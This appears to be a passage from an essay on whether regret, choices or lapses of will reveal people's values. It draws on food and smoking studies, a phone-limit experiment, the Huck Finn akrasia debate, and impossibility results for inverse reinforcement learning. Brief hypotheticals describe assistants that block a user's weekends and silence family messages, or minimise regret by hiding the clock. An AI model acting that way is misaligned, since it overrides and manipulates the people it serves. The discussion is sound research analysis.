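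Maya's resolution does well on all of these tests. Staying up does her more harm than good, she prefers the early night for most of the day, and at 9 pm she takes steps against what she will want at midnight. Elster's test is less one-sided than it looks, though, because at midnight she could also act against the resolution by switching off her alarm. Someone who thinks that each preference is genuine while it lasts can reject all of these tests.

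### Indulgence without regret

If regret marks the conflict between what Maya wants and what she endorses, developers should not treat watching videos late at night as a vice in itself. Vosgerau and his co-authors make this argument about food. They reviewed 291 experiments on self-control and eating, published from 1998 to 2018, and found that in about 96% of them, researchers treated eating tempting food as a failure, eating healthy food as a success, or both. In two thirds, researchers assumed that participants put health above pleasure in the long run. Vosgerau and his co-authors propose defining a self-control failure as a choice that goes against a more important long-term goal and that the person expects to regret. This definition counts a new vegetarian giving in to a chicken salad as a failure, but not someone happily eating pizza.

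Ordinary people seem to agree. In one experiment, 413 participants read about a Mr A who chose either chocolate cake or fruit salad for dessert. Of those who read that he chose the cake, 61.5% thought he would not see it as a self-control failure. In another experiment, with 805 participants, the researchers also varied his goals. When Mr A was limiting his calories and was sure he would regret the cake, 81.7% thought he would see a failure, compared with 9.0% when he had no such worry. Results were similar for the fruit salad. When he had chronic heartburn, had been told by his doctor to avoid acidic food and was sure he would regret the fruit, the figure was 62.0%, compared with 8.4% otherwise. The wording of these stories strongly suggests the answer, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The stories also change the goal and the regret together, so the results can't show which one mattered.

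A third experiment used real choices. At a Korean university, 93 students chose between a cinema voucher worth about $9 and a pen worth about $1. For some, the voucher was valid only on the Saturday before exam week, and for others only on the Saturday after it. The students rated how much they would regret taking the voucher on a scale from 1 to 7, and the first group averaged 4.57 and the second 3.18. Even so, 53% of the first group took it, compared with 82% of the second.

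The researchers' evidence doesn't fully support counting that 53% as self-control failures. The 4.57 is an average over everyone offered the early voucher, including the students who chose the pen. Those who took the voucher may mostly have been the ones who expected to regret it least. The researchers' own definition depends on each student's goals and expected regret, and they acknowledge that measuring each student's conflicting goals would have made them more confident.

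Vosgerau and his co-authors also disagree with White about timing. White trusts regret felt after the act, while they count only the regret a person expects when choosing. They argue that afterwards people may excuse what they did, the harm may not have arrived yet, or the goal may have changed. Much of this disagreement goes away once we separate two questions: whether someone went against their own goal at the time, which expected regret shows, and whether they cared about that goal as much as they thought, which later regret helps show. Emily expected to regret quitting, so quitting was a self-control failure by the expected-regret test, but she still discovered that she didn't want the degree. An assistant that knew only about the regret she expected would have urged her to stay.

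Guilt, like regret, can show what people value when they accept the rule they have broken. Vosgerau and his co-authors prefer regret as a measure because a self-control conflict lies within one person, whereas guilt usually involves a moral or social standard. They allow that guilt may be the more sensitive measure if people have made that standard their own.

### Smokers who wish they had never started

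Smoking provides the largest body of evidence on regret about a repeated choice. *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (2004) reports on a telephone survey of more than 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia. About 90% in each country agreed that if they had to do it over again, they would not have started smoking.

Later American data gave a lower figure. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) used a 2014 online survey that asked 1,331 smokers whether they would start again and let them answer "don't know". Of these, 71.5% said no, about 21% didn't know, and only about 8% said yes. Roughly nine in ten smokers who gave a definite answer had regrets, much as in the telephone survey. The figure may be lower mostly because unsure smokers could say "don't know", while an agree-or-disagree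 question pushes them towards one side.

These regrets tend to go with attempts to quit. Nayak and colleagues found that the odds of regret were 2.9 times as high among smokers who had tried to quit in the past year as among those who had not. But about 62% of the smokers in the study had made no attempt that year. Even if everyone who had tried also regretted starting, nearly half of the smokers with regrets had not tried. Someone who trusts choices as evidence of values can fairly ask how much those people want to stop.

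Smokers who regret starting may want to stop but think it hopeless, or they may not want to stop now. The survey question is about their first cigarettes, often smoked in adolescence, so the answers reveal little about how they view the next one. Levy and his co-authors describe an economic model by Athanasios Orphanides and David Zervos in which people don't know how easily they get addicted until they try. Some take a reasonable risk given what they know, get addicted, and regret it. In another model, quitting is so unpleasant that smokers carry on although they would be better off as non-smokers. In both models, a smoker can sincerely regret having started and still be right, by their own standards, to smoke the next cigarette.

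American regulators had to put a monetary value on such regret. In 2010 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed graphic warnings on cigarette packs, a regulation large enough to require a cost-benefit analysis. Smokers who quit gain in health but lose whatever they enjoyed about smoking. Economists call this a loss of *consumer surplus*, the value people get from a product beyond the price they pay. The FDA at first suggested that lost enjoyment might cancel half of the health gain. Health groups called the idea "wholly improper and inappropriate", while an expert hired by the tobacco industry called the method arbitrary. In its final analysis in 2011, the FDA estimated that lost enjoyment would cancel between 10% and 93% of the health gain.

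The economists Frank Chaloupka, Jonathan Gruber and Kenneth Warner argued in 2015 that smokers' lost pleasure should not count as a cost at all, because most smokers start young and most regret it. By contrast, the libertarian Reason Foundation, in *Consumer Surplus in the FDA's Tobacco Regulations*, asks regulators to count the full surplus "as revealed by smokers' or vapers' choices on the market". Chaloupka has also appealed to choices. He argued in a 2014 statement from UCSF, the medical university in San Francisco, that people who choose to quit show that they get more out of quitting than out of smoking. By the same reasoning, people who keep smoking show that they get more out of smoking than out of quitting.

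Regret does not justify counting lost pleasure as zero. If Maya gives up her late videos, she avoids a harm of 10 and loses a pleasure of 6. Her regret is sincere and correct, yet the lost pleasure still cancels 60% of the gain. If the pleasure were 9, she would still regret staying up, but losing it would cancel 90% of the gain. Accurate regret about continuing a habit shows only that the percentage is below 100, and a regulator needs to know the percentage itself. Levy and colleagues would measure gains and losses from what smokers would buy if they were well informed and free of bias. That requires estimating the size of the bias, and they found no empirical test that clearly separates rational smokers from biased ones.

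Nobody settled the argument. A federal appeals court blocked the warnings in 2012 because the FDA had not shown that they would reduce smoking, so the court never ruled on lost pleasure. When the FDA extended its rules to e-cigarettes in 2016, it calculated only how large the benefits would have to be to cover the costs. It did much the same for a new set of cigarette warnings in *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2020), estimating that the benefits would cover the costs if the information were worth about one cent per pack.

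### The limits people set on their phones

An experiment on social media is closer to Maya's situation, and it tests whether people who say they use it too much will act on what they say. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020 and installed an app on their phones to record their use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up an average of 153 minutes a day.

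At the start, 42% of participants said they had used their phones the right amount over the past three weeks, and almost nobody said too little. Those who said too much would ideally have used them 34% less. These answers record the judgement that regret contains, but not whether participants felt the pain.

The researchers then randomly offered some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit at once. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, but 89% set limits tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. Access to the tool reduced use of the six kinds of app by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks. People who said they wanted to cut down more tended to set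 tighter limits.

The gym experiment described earlier showed that people sometimes accept commitments they don't understand. Allcott and colleagues answer that their participants kept limits in place for weeks, whereas the gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. This is a good reply, but the surveys encouraged participants to set limits that matched their stated ideals, and that encouragement alone would make the limits and ideals match. The researchers themselves expect that simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect.

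The researchers also picked about a quarter of all participants at random, whether or not they had the tool, and offered them $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day. It still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps today apparently makes people want them more tomorrow. The researchers included this effect in a model in which temptation affects people's choices at the moment of use but not their plans. They estimated that permanently removing self-control problems would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This long-run figure is more than twice the 22 minutes because each lapse also strengthens the habit.

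The excess varies widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put it at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over an hour for 32%. A recommender that assumed everyone was like Maya would be wrong about many of its users.

If strictly enforced, the limits participants set for themselves would have cut their earlier total phone use by 53 minutes a day, but participants could usually postpone a limit after a short wait, and often did. About half of the time they saved on the six kinds of app went to other apps on the phone. The limits did not reliably improve overall well-being, though people who had them reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep over their phones. Someone who trusts choices could say that the postponements show what participants really wanted, while someone who trusts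 regret could see them as more of the same lapses.

The experiment cannot show which of these readings is right, because the 31% estimate already uses people's plans as the standard. The model counts any minute a person would not have chosen in advance as excess. If Maya's 11 pm limit was too strict from the start, the model would count some of her only free time as a self-control problem.

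## The view that the weak-willed act can be wiser than the judgement

Maya's resolution to stop at 11 pm might be the mistake. If she needs those two hours more than she admits, giving in is sensible, even though she calls it weakness and regrets it at breakfast. In a 1999 paper, the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder gave the name *inverse akrasia* to cases like this, where the judgement is wrong and the act is right. Their main example comes from Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, and much of the later debate is about how to interpret that example.

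### Huck and Jim

Huck, a boy of 13 or 14, is running away from an abusive father and drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near the place where Jim expects to be free, Huck starts to feel guilty. Most people he grew up with in Missouri treat slavery as an ordinary kind of ownership, so he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. Then Jim says he will have his children stolen out of slavery if their owner won't sell them. Huck is horrified, decides to turn Jim in, and immediately feels happy and "light as a feather".

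Huck paddles off to turn Jim in, and Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. Two men hunting for runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He returns to the raft miserable, sure that he has done wrong because he was too weak to do right.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, brought this episode into philosophy. He points out that all of Huck's reasons, about property and about what he owes Miss Watson, favour turning Jim in. Only a feeling holds him back, and when Jim thanks him, he slows down and feels sick. Bennett describes a conflict between a bad morality and sympathy, by which he means a feeling for someone and not a judgement about what to do. Huck acts on his sympathy, and so does the right thing through weakness of will.

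Suppose an assistant had to learn Huck's values from this episode. If it treated his guilt as evidence that he had acted wrongly, it would conclude that he should have handed Jim over, and it might remind him of his resolution next time. His relief when he made the resolution would seem to support this conclusion. So would Frankfurt's test of which desire a person wants to be moved by, since Huck wishes he had the nerve to tell. An assistant that learned only from what Huck did would help him protect Jim.

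But always trusting the act would fail in other cases. Bennett imagines a sick, frightened child who clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she gives way, she acts on the same kind of feeling as Huck, and she may be wrong to. So Bennett refuses to give his sympathies a "blank cheque". He would use them to test his principles, and he thinks the poet Wilfred Owen did something like this when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a near-pacifist. Yet Bennett also thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, and that a soldier horrified by particular incidents would have been right not to become a pacifist because of them.

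### An older case

Aristotle knew of a sophistical argument that folly combined with weakness of will is excellence, because a weak person with foolish beliefs would fail to act on them and so would do the right thing. He also discussed Neoptolemus, a young warrior in Sophocles's play *Philoctetes*. Odysseus persuades Neoptolemus to trick Philoctetes out of his bow to help defeat Troy. Neoptolemus lies and gets the bow, but he grows ashamed, confesses, and eventually gives it back.

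Arpaly and Schroeder count the confession as inverse akrasia. Holton disagrees in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*. Neoptolemus knew all along that the lie was dishonourable, and Aristotle describes him as having given up the belief that he should tell it. By the time he confesses, he is no longer acting against his judgement. An assistant could learn the right lesson from Neoptolemus by asking him afterwards what he thought he should have done. But if it asked Huck on his return to the raft, he would say that he should have turned Jim in.

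### Arpaly's argument

Arpaly starts from the fact that a person's better judgement is a belief like any other. It depends on which considerations the person notices and how much weight they give each one, so it can be mistaken or badly supported. Huck's judgement rests mainly on Miss Watson's property rights and leaves out his friendship with Jim.

She next argues that people can respond to reasons they have never thought through. *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) sets out her reading of Huck before disputing it. On that reading, Huck spends his days on the raft taking in evidence that Jim is a person just like him. He never puts this into words, but it is largely why he can't betray Jim. He is therefore responding to something important that his judgement leaves out.

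Finally, Arpaly holds that an act's rationality depends on how well it fits everything the person believes and wants. A conflict with one belief counts against the act, but only as much as that belief deserves. Arpaly's example is Emily, the restless chemistry student from the previous section. Her talents don't suit the subject, and the thriving students are very different from her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if her feelings drive her to quit, she goes against her belief that she should finish but acts in line with many of her other beliefs. She may still be unable to explain her behaviour.

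Arpaly writes in her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in the online post *Rational Akrasia* (2009), that following one's best judgement can be "significantly irrational" where acting against it would be "only trivially so". She is not recommending akrasia, and nobody could follow such a recommendation. If Emily thought "my feelings are good evidence that I should quit, so I'll quit", she would have changed her judgement and would no longer be akratic. But a friend, or an assistant with a long record of Emily's moods, could notice that her feelings fit the facts better than her judgement does while she still holds that judgement.

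Alison McIntyre and Robert Audi had made similar arguments in 1990. McIntyre wrote that people can be sensitive to reasons that they cannot recognise intellectually. Audi argued that going against one's judgement always counts somewhat against an act's rationality, but that the act can still be rational overall if the judgement doesn't fit the person's other beliefs and wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, McIntyre implicitly criticised her earlier view in 2006 for equating what is rational with what a person has most reason to do. Her earlier view had left out how well the person reasons, which is separate from whether they do the right thing.

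### Emotions as evidence

If people respond to reasons they haven't recognised, something other than judgement must be detecting those reasons. Karen Jones and Christine Tappolet both stressed the role of emotion in rational akrasia in 2003. Emotions arise and affect people to some extent independently of conscious thought, so they can register things that judgement has missed. In an encyclopedia entry on weakness of will, Tappolet, citing Jones, raises the possibility that acting on an emotion can sometimes be a way of acting in the light of the good. If so, Huck's feeling sick in the canoe hindered his plan but may also have been how he noticed what the plan would do to Jim.

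An emotion can correct a mistaken judgement only to the extent that it doesn't share the judgement's mistakes, and Clarke argues that Huck's emotions do share them. When Jim talks of rescuing his children, Huck feels sorry for their owner, a man he has never met, but shows no sympathy for the children or their mother. Near the end of the novel, Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer find Jim locked in a cabin and could easily free him, but they drag out the rescue for about three weeks to make it more like an adventure story. Huck seems untroubled, even though they fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders and hide a piece of a candlestick in Jim's food that badly damages his teeth.

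Holton sets these last chapters aside because Twain seems to have stopped portraying Huck's psychology carefully. That is reasonable, but his reason doesn't apply to the point about the children's owner, which comes from the same chapter as the rescue. Huck's sympathy was a better guide than his principles when he faced the slave hunters, but someone who relied on sympathy in general would have gone wrong within the same few pages.

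### Is the act still irrational?

Many philosophers reply that Arpaly has changed the subject. They argue that a person who ignores their own conclusion about what to do is reasoning badly, however well things turn out.

Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and ‘rational’ akrasia*, accepts that akrasia is always incoherent but argues that there are two ways out of it. He distinguishes two versions of the rule that Huck breaks:

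- If you judge that you ought to do something, then rationality requires you to intend to do it.
- Rationality requires that, if you judge that you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

Under the first rule, once Huck judges that he ought to turn Jim in, rationality requires him to intend to do it. The second rule forbids only holding that judgement without the intention, so Huck can also comply by dropping the judgement. For Hinchman, dropping it counts as reasoning if Huck does so because he has good grounds to mistrust it, and not because he forgets or gets confused. Finding that he can't bring himself to act on the judgement might give him such grounds.

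Tenenbaum's example of this second way out is a man with anorexic tendencies who resolves to stop eating desserts, although they would do him no harm. When a dessert arrives, he reconsiders, decides that he shouldn't let his weight control him, and eats it. Tenenbaum sees nothing irrational or weak in this. Huck doesn't reconsider in this way, because it doesn't occur to him that his beliefs about slavery could be wrong. On Bennett's reading, he gives up on morality altogether and decides to do whatever is easiest at the time. Joshi (2017) similarly argues that the irrationality of people like Huck lies in their beliefs, not their actions.

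These philosophers disagree about whether to call Huck's act rational, but they could all agree that his judgement is what needs to change. Someone designing an assistant can use that point without settling the disagreement. When a person repeatedly fails to act on a judgement, the assistant has a reason to ask whether the judgement is right, as well as a reason to help them keep to it.

### Was it luck?

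The philosopher Zoë Johnson King objects that people do something by accident if they have no idea they are doing it, so if Huck has no idea that he is doing right, he does right by accident. Holton thinks this principle is too strong. To turn left, a cyclist first briefly turns the handlebars to the right, which makes the bicycle lean. Most cyclists have no idea that they do this, but they don't do it by accident, because they learned it and do it reliably. *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons* makes a related distinction between being competent to act on a reason and being competent to work out by deliberating that one has it.

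The comparison suggests a way to tell skill from luck. A skilled cyclist steers differently when the road bends differently, and if Huck was responding to Jim's humanity, he would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. One episode can't show whether he would have. Arpaly describes Ron, a Jewish extremist who would like to kill a woman named Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish. His reason has little to do with why sparing her is right, and someone who saw only that Tamara was unharmed would learn nothing about Ron's respect for human life.

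Clarke thinks Huck's motive is similarly uncertain. Huck may have grasped, without realising it, that Jim is a person, or he may have grasped only that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than most enslaved people got. Either would explain why he lied to the slave hunters. But they lead to different predictions about how he will treat the next enslaved person he meets, and Clarke notes that Huck shows no particular concern for the dozen or so others he later meets. So an assistant that learned from Huck's act would handle Jim's case correctly, but it could easily generalise wrongly to other cases.

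### Guilt either way

Huck may not have acted against his judgement at all. His thoughts, feelings and behaviour are all evidence of what he judged, but Tenenbaum doubts that any of them settles the matter. Holton found further evidence in the version that Twain prepared for a reading tour in 1895, which adds a line in which Huck, paddling away from Jim, can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. Holton concludes that Huck was too conflicted to have formed a judgement he could act against. Holton still accepts that inverse akrasia is common, but he doubts that people often do the right thing for the right reasons with no awareness that they are doing so.

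In a passage from Twain's notes of 1896, Huck complains that his conscience is about to keep him awake for a week because he didn't give Jim up, and would have done the same if he had. In the novel, he reckons that he would have felt just as bad if he had turned Jim in. If so, his guilt on the raft is no evidence that he should have done it. An assistant would see only the guilt that followed the choice he made, and so would be misled. Holton takes Twain to be describing conscience as a monitor that checks people's conduct against whatever rules they have picked up, even when those rules conflict. How far this is true of real people is a question for experiments on guilt and on what people regard as someone's "true self".

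### What a lapse can show

As Bennett admits, readers side with Huck's act because they already know that slavery is wrong. He can call Huck's morality bad because he doesn't share it, but nobody can coherently say that their own morality is bad. At most, they can say that their principles probably contain some mistakes that they can't identify.

Another boy, whose parents are abolitionists, might resolve to hide a man who has escaped from slavery but, when two armed men question him, lose his nerve and tell them where the man is. Like Huck, he would have broken a resolution under pressure and felt guilty, but in his case the guilt would be right and the act wrong. A system that knew only that each boy had acted against his judgement and felt guilty couldn't tell which of them had done the right thing.

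Huck's act is therefore better evidence of what he cares about than of what is good. He acted against his principles and lied to armed men to protect Jim, which is fairly strong evidence that he cares about him. But his act adds nothing to the case against slavery, which would be just as strong if he had turned Jim in. People can also care a great deal about things that are bad for them or for others, and their lapses are just as good evidence of those cares.

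An observer of an akratic episode learns that two things the person may value are in conflict, one reflected in the judgement and the other in the act. The episode alone doesn't settle which should take priority. Even a rule of siding with people's resolutions wouldn't have settled it for Huck, because his decision to turn Jim in conflicted with his much earlier promise to Jim not to tell. Holton thinks Huck plausibly showed weakness of will twice, first in deciding to break that promise and then in failing to turn Jim in.

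McIntyre came to a similar view about the label "weak-willed". Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, describes McIntyre's example of a newlywed who has resolved not to look at an attractive stranger on the bus and then takes another peek. Anyone who calls this weakness has to "choose sides" and blame the peek, when the resolution might have been unreasonable. Yao adds that people can use strength of will, like diligence, for good or bad ends. So someone who fights hard to keep a resolution shows how much it matters to them, but they may still be better off without it.

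Most real cases are less morally clear than Huck's. Suppose a father, Daniel, vows to work every weekend until he is promoted. Most Saturdays he stops working by noon and takes his daughter to the park, and on Sunday night he feels guilty about the unfinished work. An assistant that learned from his guilt would block out his weekends for work and silence messages from his family, while one that learned from his behaviour would stop mentioning the work. Daniel may have made the vow without considering how quickly his daughter is growing up. But he may also need the promotion to pay the rent, and find the park more pleasant than working.

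The pattern of his lapses would help separate these possibilities. If he stops working when his daughter is at home but works all weekend when she is at her grandmother's, he is probably responding to her. If he stops just as early to watch television when she is away, he is more likely avoiding the work. Similarly, Maya's late nights probably meet a need she ignored when she made her resolution if they come mainly after days when she has had no time to herself, but probably not if she stays up whenever the next video starts by itself.

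Even a clear pattern would not show whether Daniel should keep his vow. If he learned that he nearly always stops for his daughter, he might decide that the vow was a mistake, or he might decide that the rent comes first this year and ask her grandmother to look after her more often.

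## The view that no signal shows values without added assumptions

Maya's late nights fit all three views so far. They might show what she values most, present bias, or a resolution that was too strict. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that even a very long record of her behavior couldn't decide between these readings, and neither could knowing exactly what she would do in every possible situation.

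### Planners and rewards

Their argument concerns *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, for example, that engineers have used these methods to guide self-driving cars by inferring expert drivers' goals.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as two parts. The *reward*, R, represents what the person wants by giving a number to each thing they could do in each situation. The *planner*, p, turns the reward into behaviour, and contains the person's reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both parts from it. Even perfect knowledge of that behaviour doesn't determine either part, much as knowing that two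 numbers multiply to 12 doesn't determine either number.

At least four planner-reward pairs predict the same nights for Maya:

- She wants the videos more than the sleep, and plans well.
- She wants the sleep more, but her planner gives too much weight to the present.
- She wants the sleep more, and her planner always picks whatever she wants least.
- She wants nothing at all, and her planner makes her watch videos until 1 am regardless.

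The last pair shows why the general result is easy to prove. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the behaviour observed, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. If developers assume nothing about the planner, then whatever their system does for Maya, they can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

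On this view, even looking inside a person's head would not show what they value without added assumptions. Armstrong describes a simple agent whose whole program we know. It presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. The same program fits three interpretations of the switch. It may work like coercive brain surgery and stop the agent from doing what it wants, it may free the agent from a rule that was stopping it, or it may change what the agent wants.

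Armstrong and Mindermann give a more hopeful example about poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She decides to call. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that he will. If we could read the steps of her reasoning, we could tell which explanation is right. But the steps in a brain don't come with labels, so we would already have to know that the one we label "estimate from the cards" really is such an estimate.

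### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They give two arguments that the rule doesn't help here.

Absurd pairs are very simple. A program for "Maya wants nothing and just does what she does" needs little more than a description of what she does. A realistic pair has to contain more, such as the strength of each of her biases. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic pair has to include how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to classify the effect as a bias rather than a taste, and the behaviour doesn't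 contain that information.

This argument is suggestive, but Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture. A realistic pair is complicated, but that doesn't show that anything simpler would produce the same behaviour. Human behaviour is also very complicated, and the shortest way to describe it might be in terms of what people want and how they go wrong. The laws of physics contain more information about what might have happened than a bare list of events does, and we don't reject them for that reason.

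The other argument doesn't have this gap. We can put a minus sign in front of both parts of the correct planner-reward pair for Maya. The new reward is the opposite of hers, and the new planner treats every reward as its opposite. The two changes cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish Maya from a woman who hates everything Maya likes and fails at everything she attempts.

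Nobody would take this second woman seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must rule her out using something besides observation and a preference for simplicity, namely the normative assumptions introduced earlier. People share many of these assumptions, so they often agree about each other's motives and hardly notice that they are assuming anything. But they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and within a culture, and that some people change their judgements when they hear an argument for a different answer.

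### How many assumptions would be enough?

A few obvious assumptions might be enough to identify a person's values. One reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich with it when he could have stabbed himself. He thought this was reason enough to reject the theory that he always does what he wants least. Armstrong agreed that any particular absurd theory is easy to reject, but replied that a vast number of others remain, and that anyone who excludes them one at a time is in effect specifying the right answer by hand.

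Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, says that the result is neither irrelevant nor a reason for radical scepticism. In his optimistic scenario, people label a few examples for a system, such as "this is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational". The system can then make sense of psychology papers, novels and other writing about human motives, which would otherwise be just more behaviour to predict. In his pessimistic scenario, the brain uses much of the same machinery for biases and preferences, so a system that learns from a few labels goes wrong when it meets a new kind of case.

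Today's chatbots discuss temptation and regret much as people do, which supports the optimistic scenario for ordinary cases. This evidence helps less with Maya's case, because people who have heard the whole story still disagree about her.

### Regret as a normative assumption

In a 2017 post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong tried out one of these added assumptions, that people's feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about their reward. The aim was to see which planner-reward pairs remain under that assumption.

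In his example, someone has an equal chance of being given a sword or an iPhone, and then says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". Four numbers describe what this person wants:

- α is how much more they want the sword than the iPhone.
- β is how much they like saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- γ is how much is added to β if they got the sword.
- δ is how much is added to β if they got the iPhone.

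Any of these can be negative. Suppose the person says "happy" after getting the sword and "unhappy" after getting the iPhone. If they are fully rational, they say whatever they most want to say, so β + γ must be at least zero and β + δ at most zero. If they are fully anti-rational, they always do what they want least, so both conditions are reversed. α doesn't appear in either case, because the person didn't choose which gift arrived. An observer who treats the remark as just more behaviour therefore learns only which words the person likes to say.

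If we add the assumption about regret, the person's complaint about the iPhone implies that α is at least zero. This rules out every pair in which they would rather have had the iPhone, but still allows an anti-rational person who wants the sword and also wants to hide this. Such a person fails at whatever they try, including lying, so they tell the truth by accident.

Choices can help here. Suppose the person could have made getting the sword more likely. If they tried to get it and were then happy with it, the simplest explanation is that they are rational. If they tried to avoid it and then said they were happy with it, they look anti-rational. Someone could still be rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech, but that requires a more complicated planner. So once regret has supplied a starting point, a preference for simple explanations becomes useful, especially if the situation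 recurs many times.

Maya's case is harder, because she chooses the videos and then says she wishes she had slept. If her remark is true, she wants sleep more than videos and her planner is faulty. The fault could be present bias or a general tendency to pick the wrong bedtime. One evening she gave her phone to her flatmate at 9 pm, which counts against the second explanation, because a person who always got bedtimes wrong would have kept it.

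Armstrong asks whether the assumption is a good one and answers "kinda", because what people's statements show about their values depends on context. A person who has just been given an iPhone by a beloved but formal relative will say they are happy with it. They may also be talking about some other gift. A developer could write exceptions for such cases, but the full list would be long and intricate. The resulting rule for when to believe people's regrets would be no simpler than an intricate theory that treats those regrets as mostly noise, so simplicity would no longer be a reason to prefer the sensible explanation.

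One remedy he suggests is to ask people which regrets are likely to be genuine, and in which situations, and to assume their answers are correct. Maya might say that she means what she writes in her diary but that her complaints to colleagues are small talk. This makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't remove it, because she could also be wrong about her own sincerity.

Armstrong also warns that regret needs to be balanced with other assumptions, "lest we simply create a regret-minimiser". Such a system could reduce Maya's regret without getting her to bed any earlier, by hiding the clock or keeping her too busy at breakfast to think about the night before. It might also steer her away from anything she would care about enough to miss. Jackie, who is torn between dance and architecture, would have less to regret if she had only one talent, but she wouldn't be better off.

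A reader of the post imagined a "hyperregret disorder", in which someone regrets every choice they make. We could learn nothing from such a person's regret about what they prefer. Armstrong later told another reader that his newer posts had mostly superseded this one.

### Inferring preferences and biases together

Other researchers began with assumptions about which biases people have. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A system that predicted this person's behaviour very accurately might still get their values wrong. So they wrote a program that calculates how probable many different combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases are, given what a person did.

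In their examples, people walk through a small town looking for lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, reaches a doughnut shop just before the café, and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch. Beth takes a longer route to the same café to avoid the tempting shop. Both discount the future in a way that makes a nearby doughnut hard to resist, but only Beth anticipates this. The researchers call Alice *naive* and Beth *sophisticated*. If Alice is naive, the program infers that she values the café only slightly more than the doughnuts, because otherwise she would have walked past the shop.

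The researchers compared the program's inferences with people's in three experiments:

- In the first, 120 participants saw earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, and rated four explanations of the latest trip. They gave the highest ratings to Alice giving in to temptation and Beth avoiding it.
- In the second, 31 participants explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without seeing earlier trips. The program and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations. For both, temptation came behind simpler ones, such as Alice not knowing that the nearer doughnut shop was open.
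- In the third, 50 participants saw someone choose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one, taking Beth's roundabout route to the café. The program gave a probability of 59% that this person preferred the café, and 54% of participants thought so.

The match in the third experiment is less impressive than it looks. The 54% has a margin of error of seven points, so participants may have been evenly split, and a share of people is a different kind of number from a probability. Still, a program that didn't account for temptation would have inferred from two visits out of three that the person preferred doughnuts. About half of the participants disagreed, so people don't just count choices.

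This work doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it relies on the kind of assumptions they say are necessary. The program models people only as roughly rational, apart from some false beliefs, random slips and one kind of impatience, and never as anti-rational. It also treats what someone would want without the impatience as their real preference, which anyone who thinks choices are the best evidence of values would dispute. The researchers tested the program against human judges, who presumably make the same assumptions, and named finding another standard as a priority. Although the introduction uses a smoker as an example, the program learns only from the routes people take and cannot use their regrets.

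### Work since 2016

Developers could try to have a system learn human biases from data instead of listing them in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues explored this approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). In the Future of Life Institute interview *Inverse reinforcement learning and the state of AI alignment with Rohin Shah*, Shah explained that the impossibility result rules out doing this in general, so he asked which weaker assumptions would still allow some reasonable inference.

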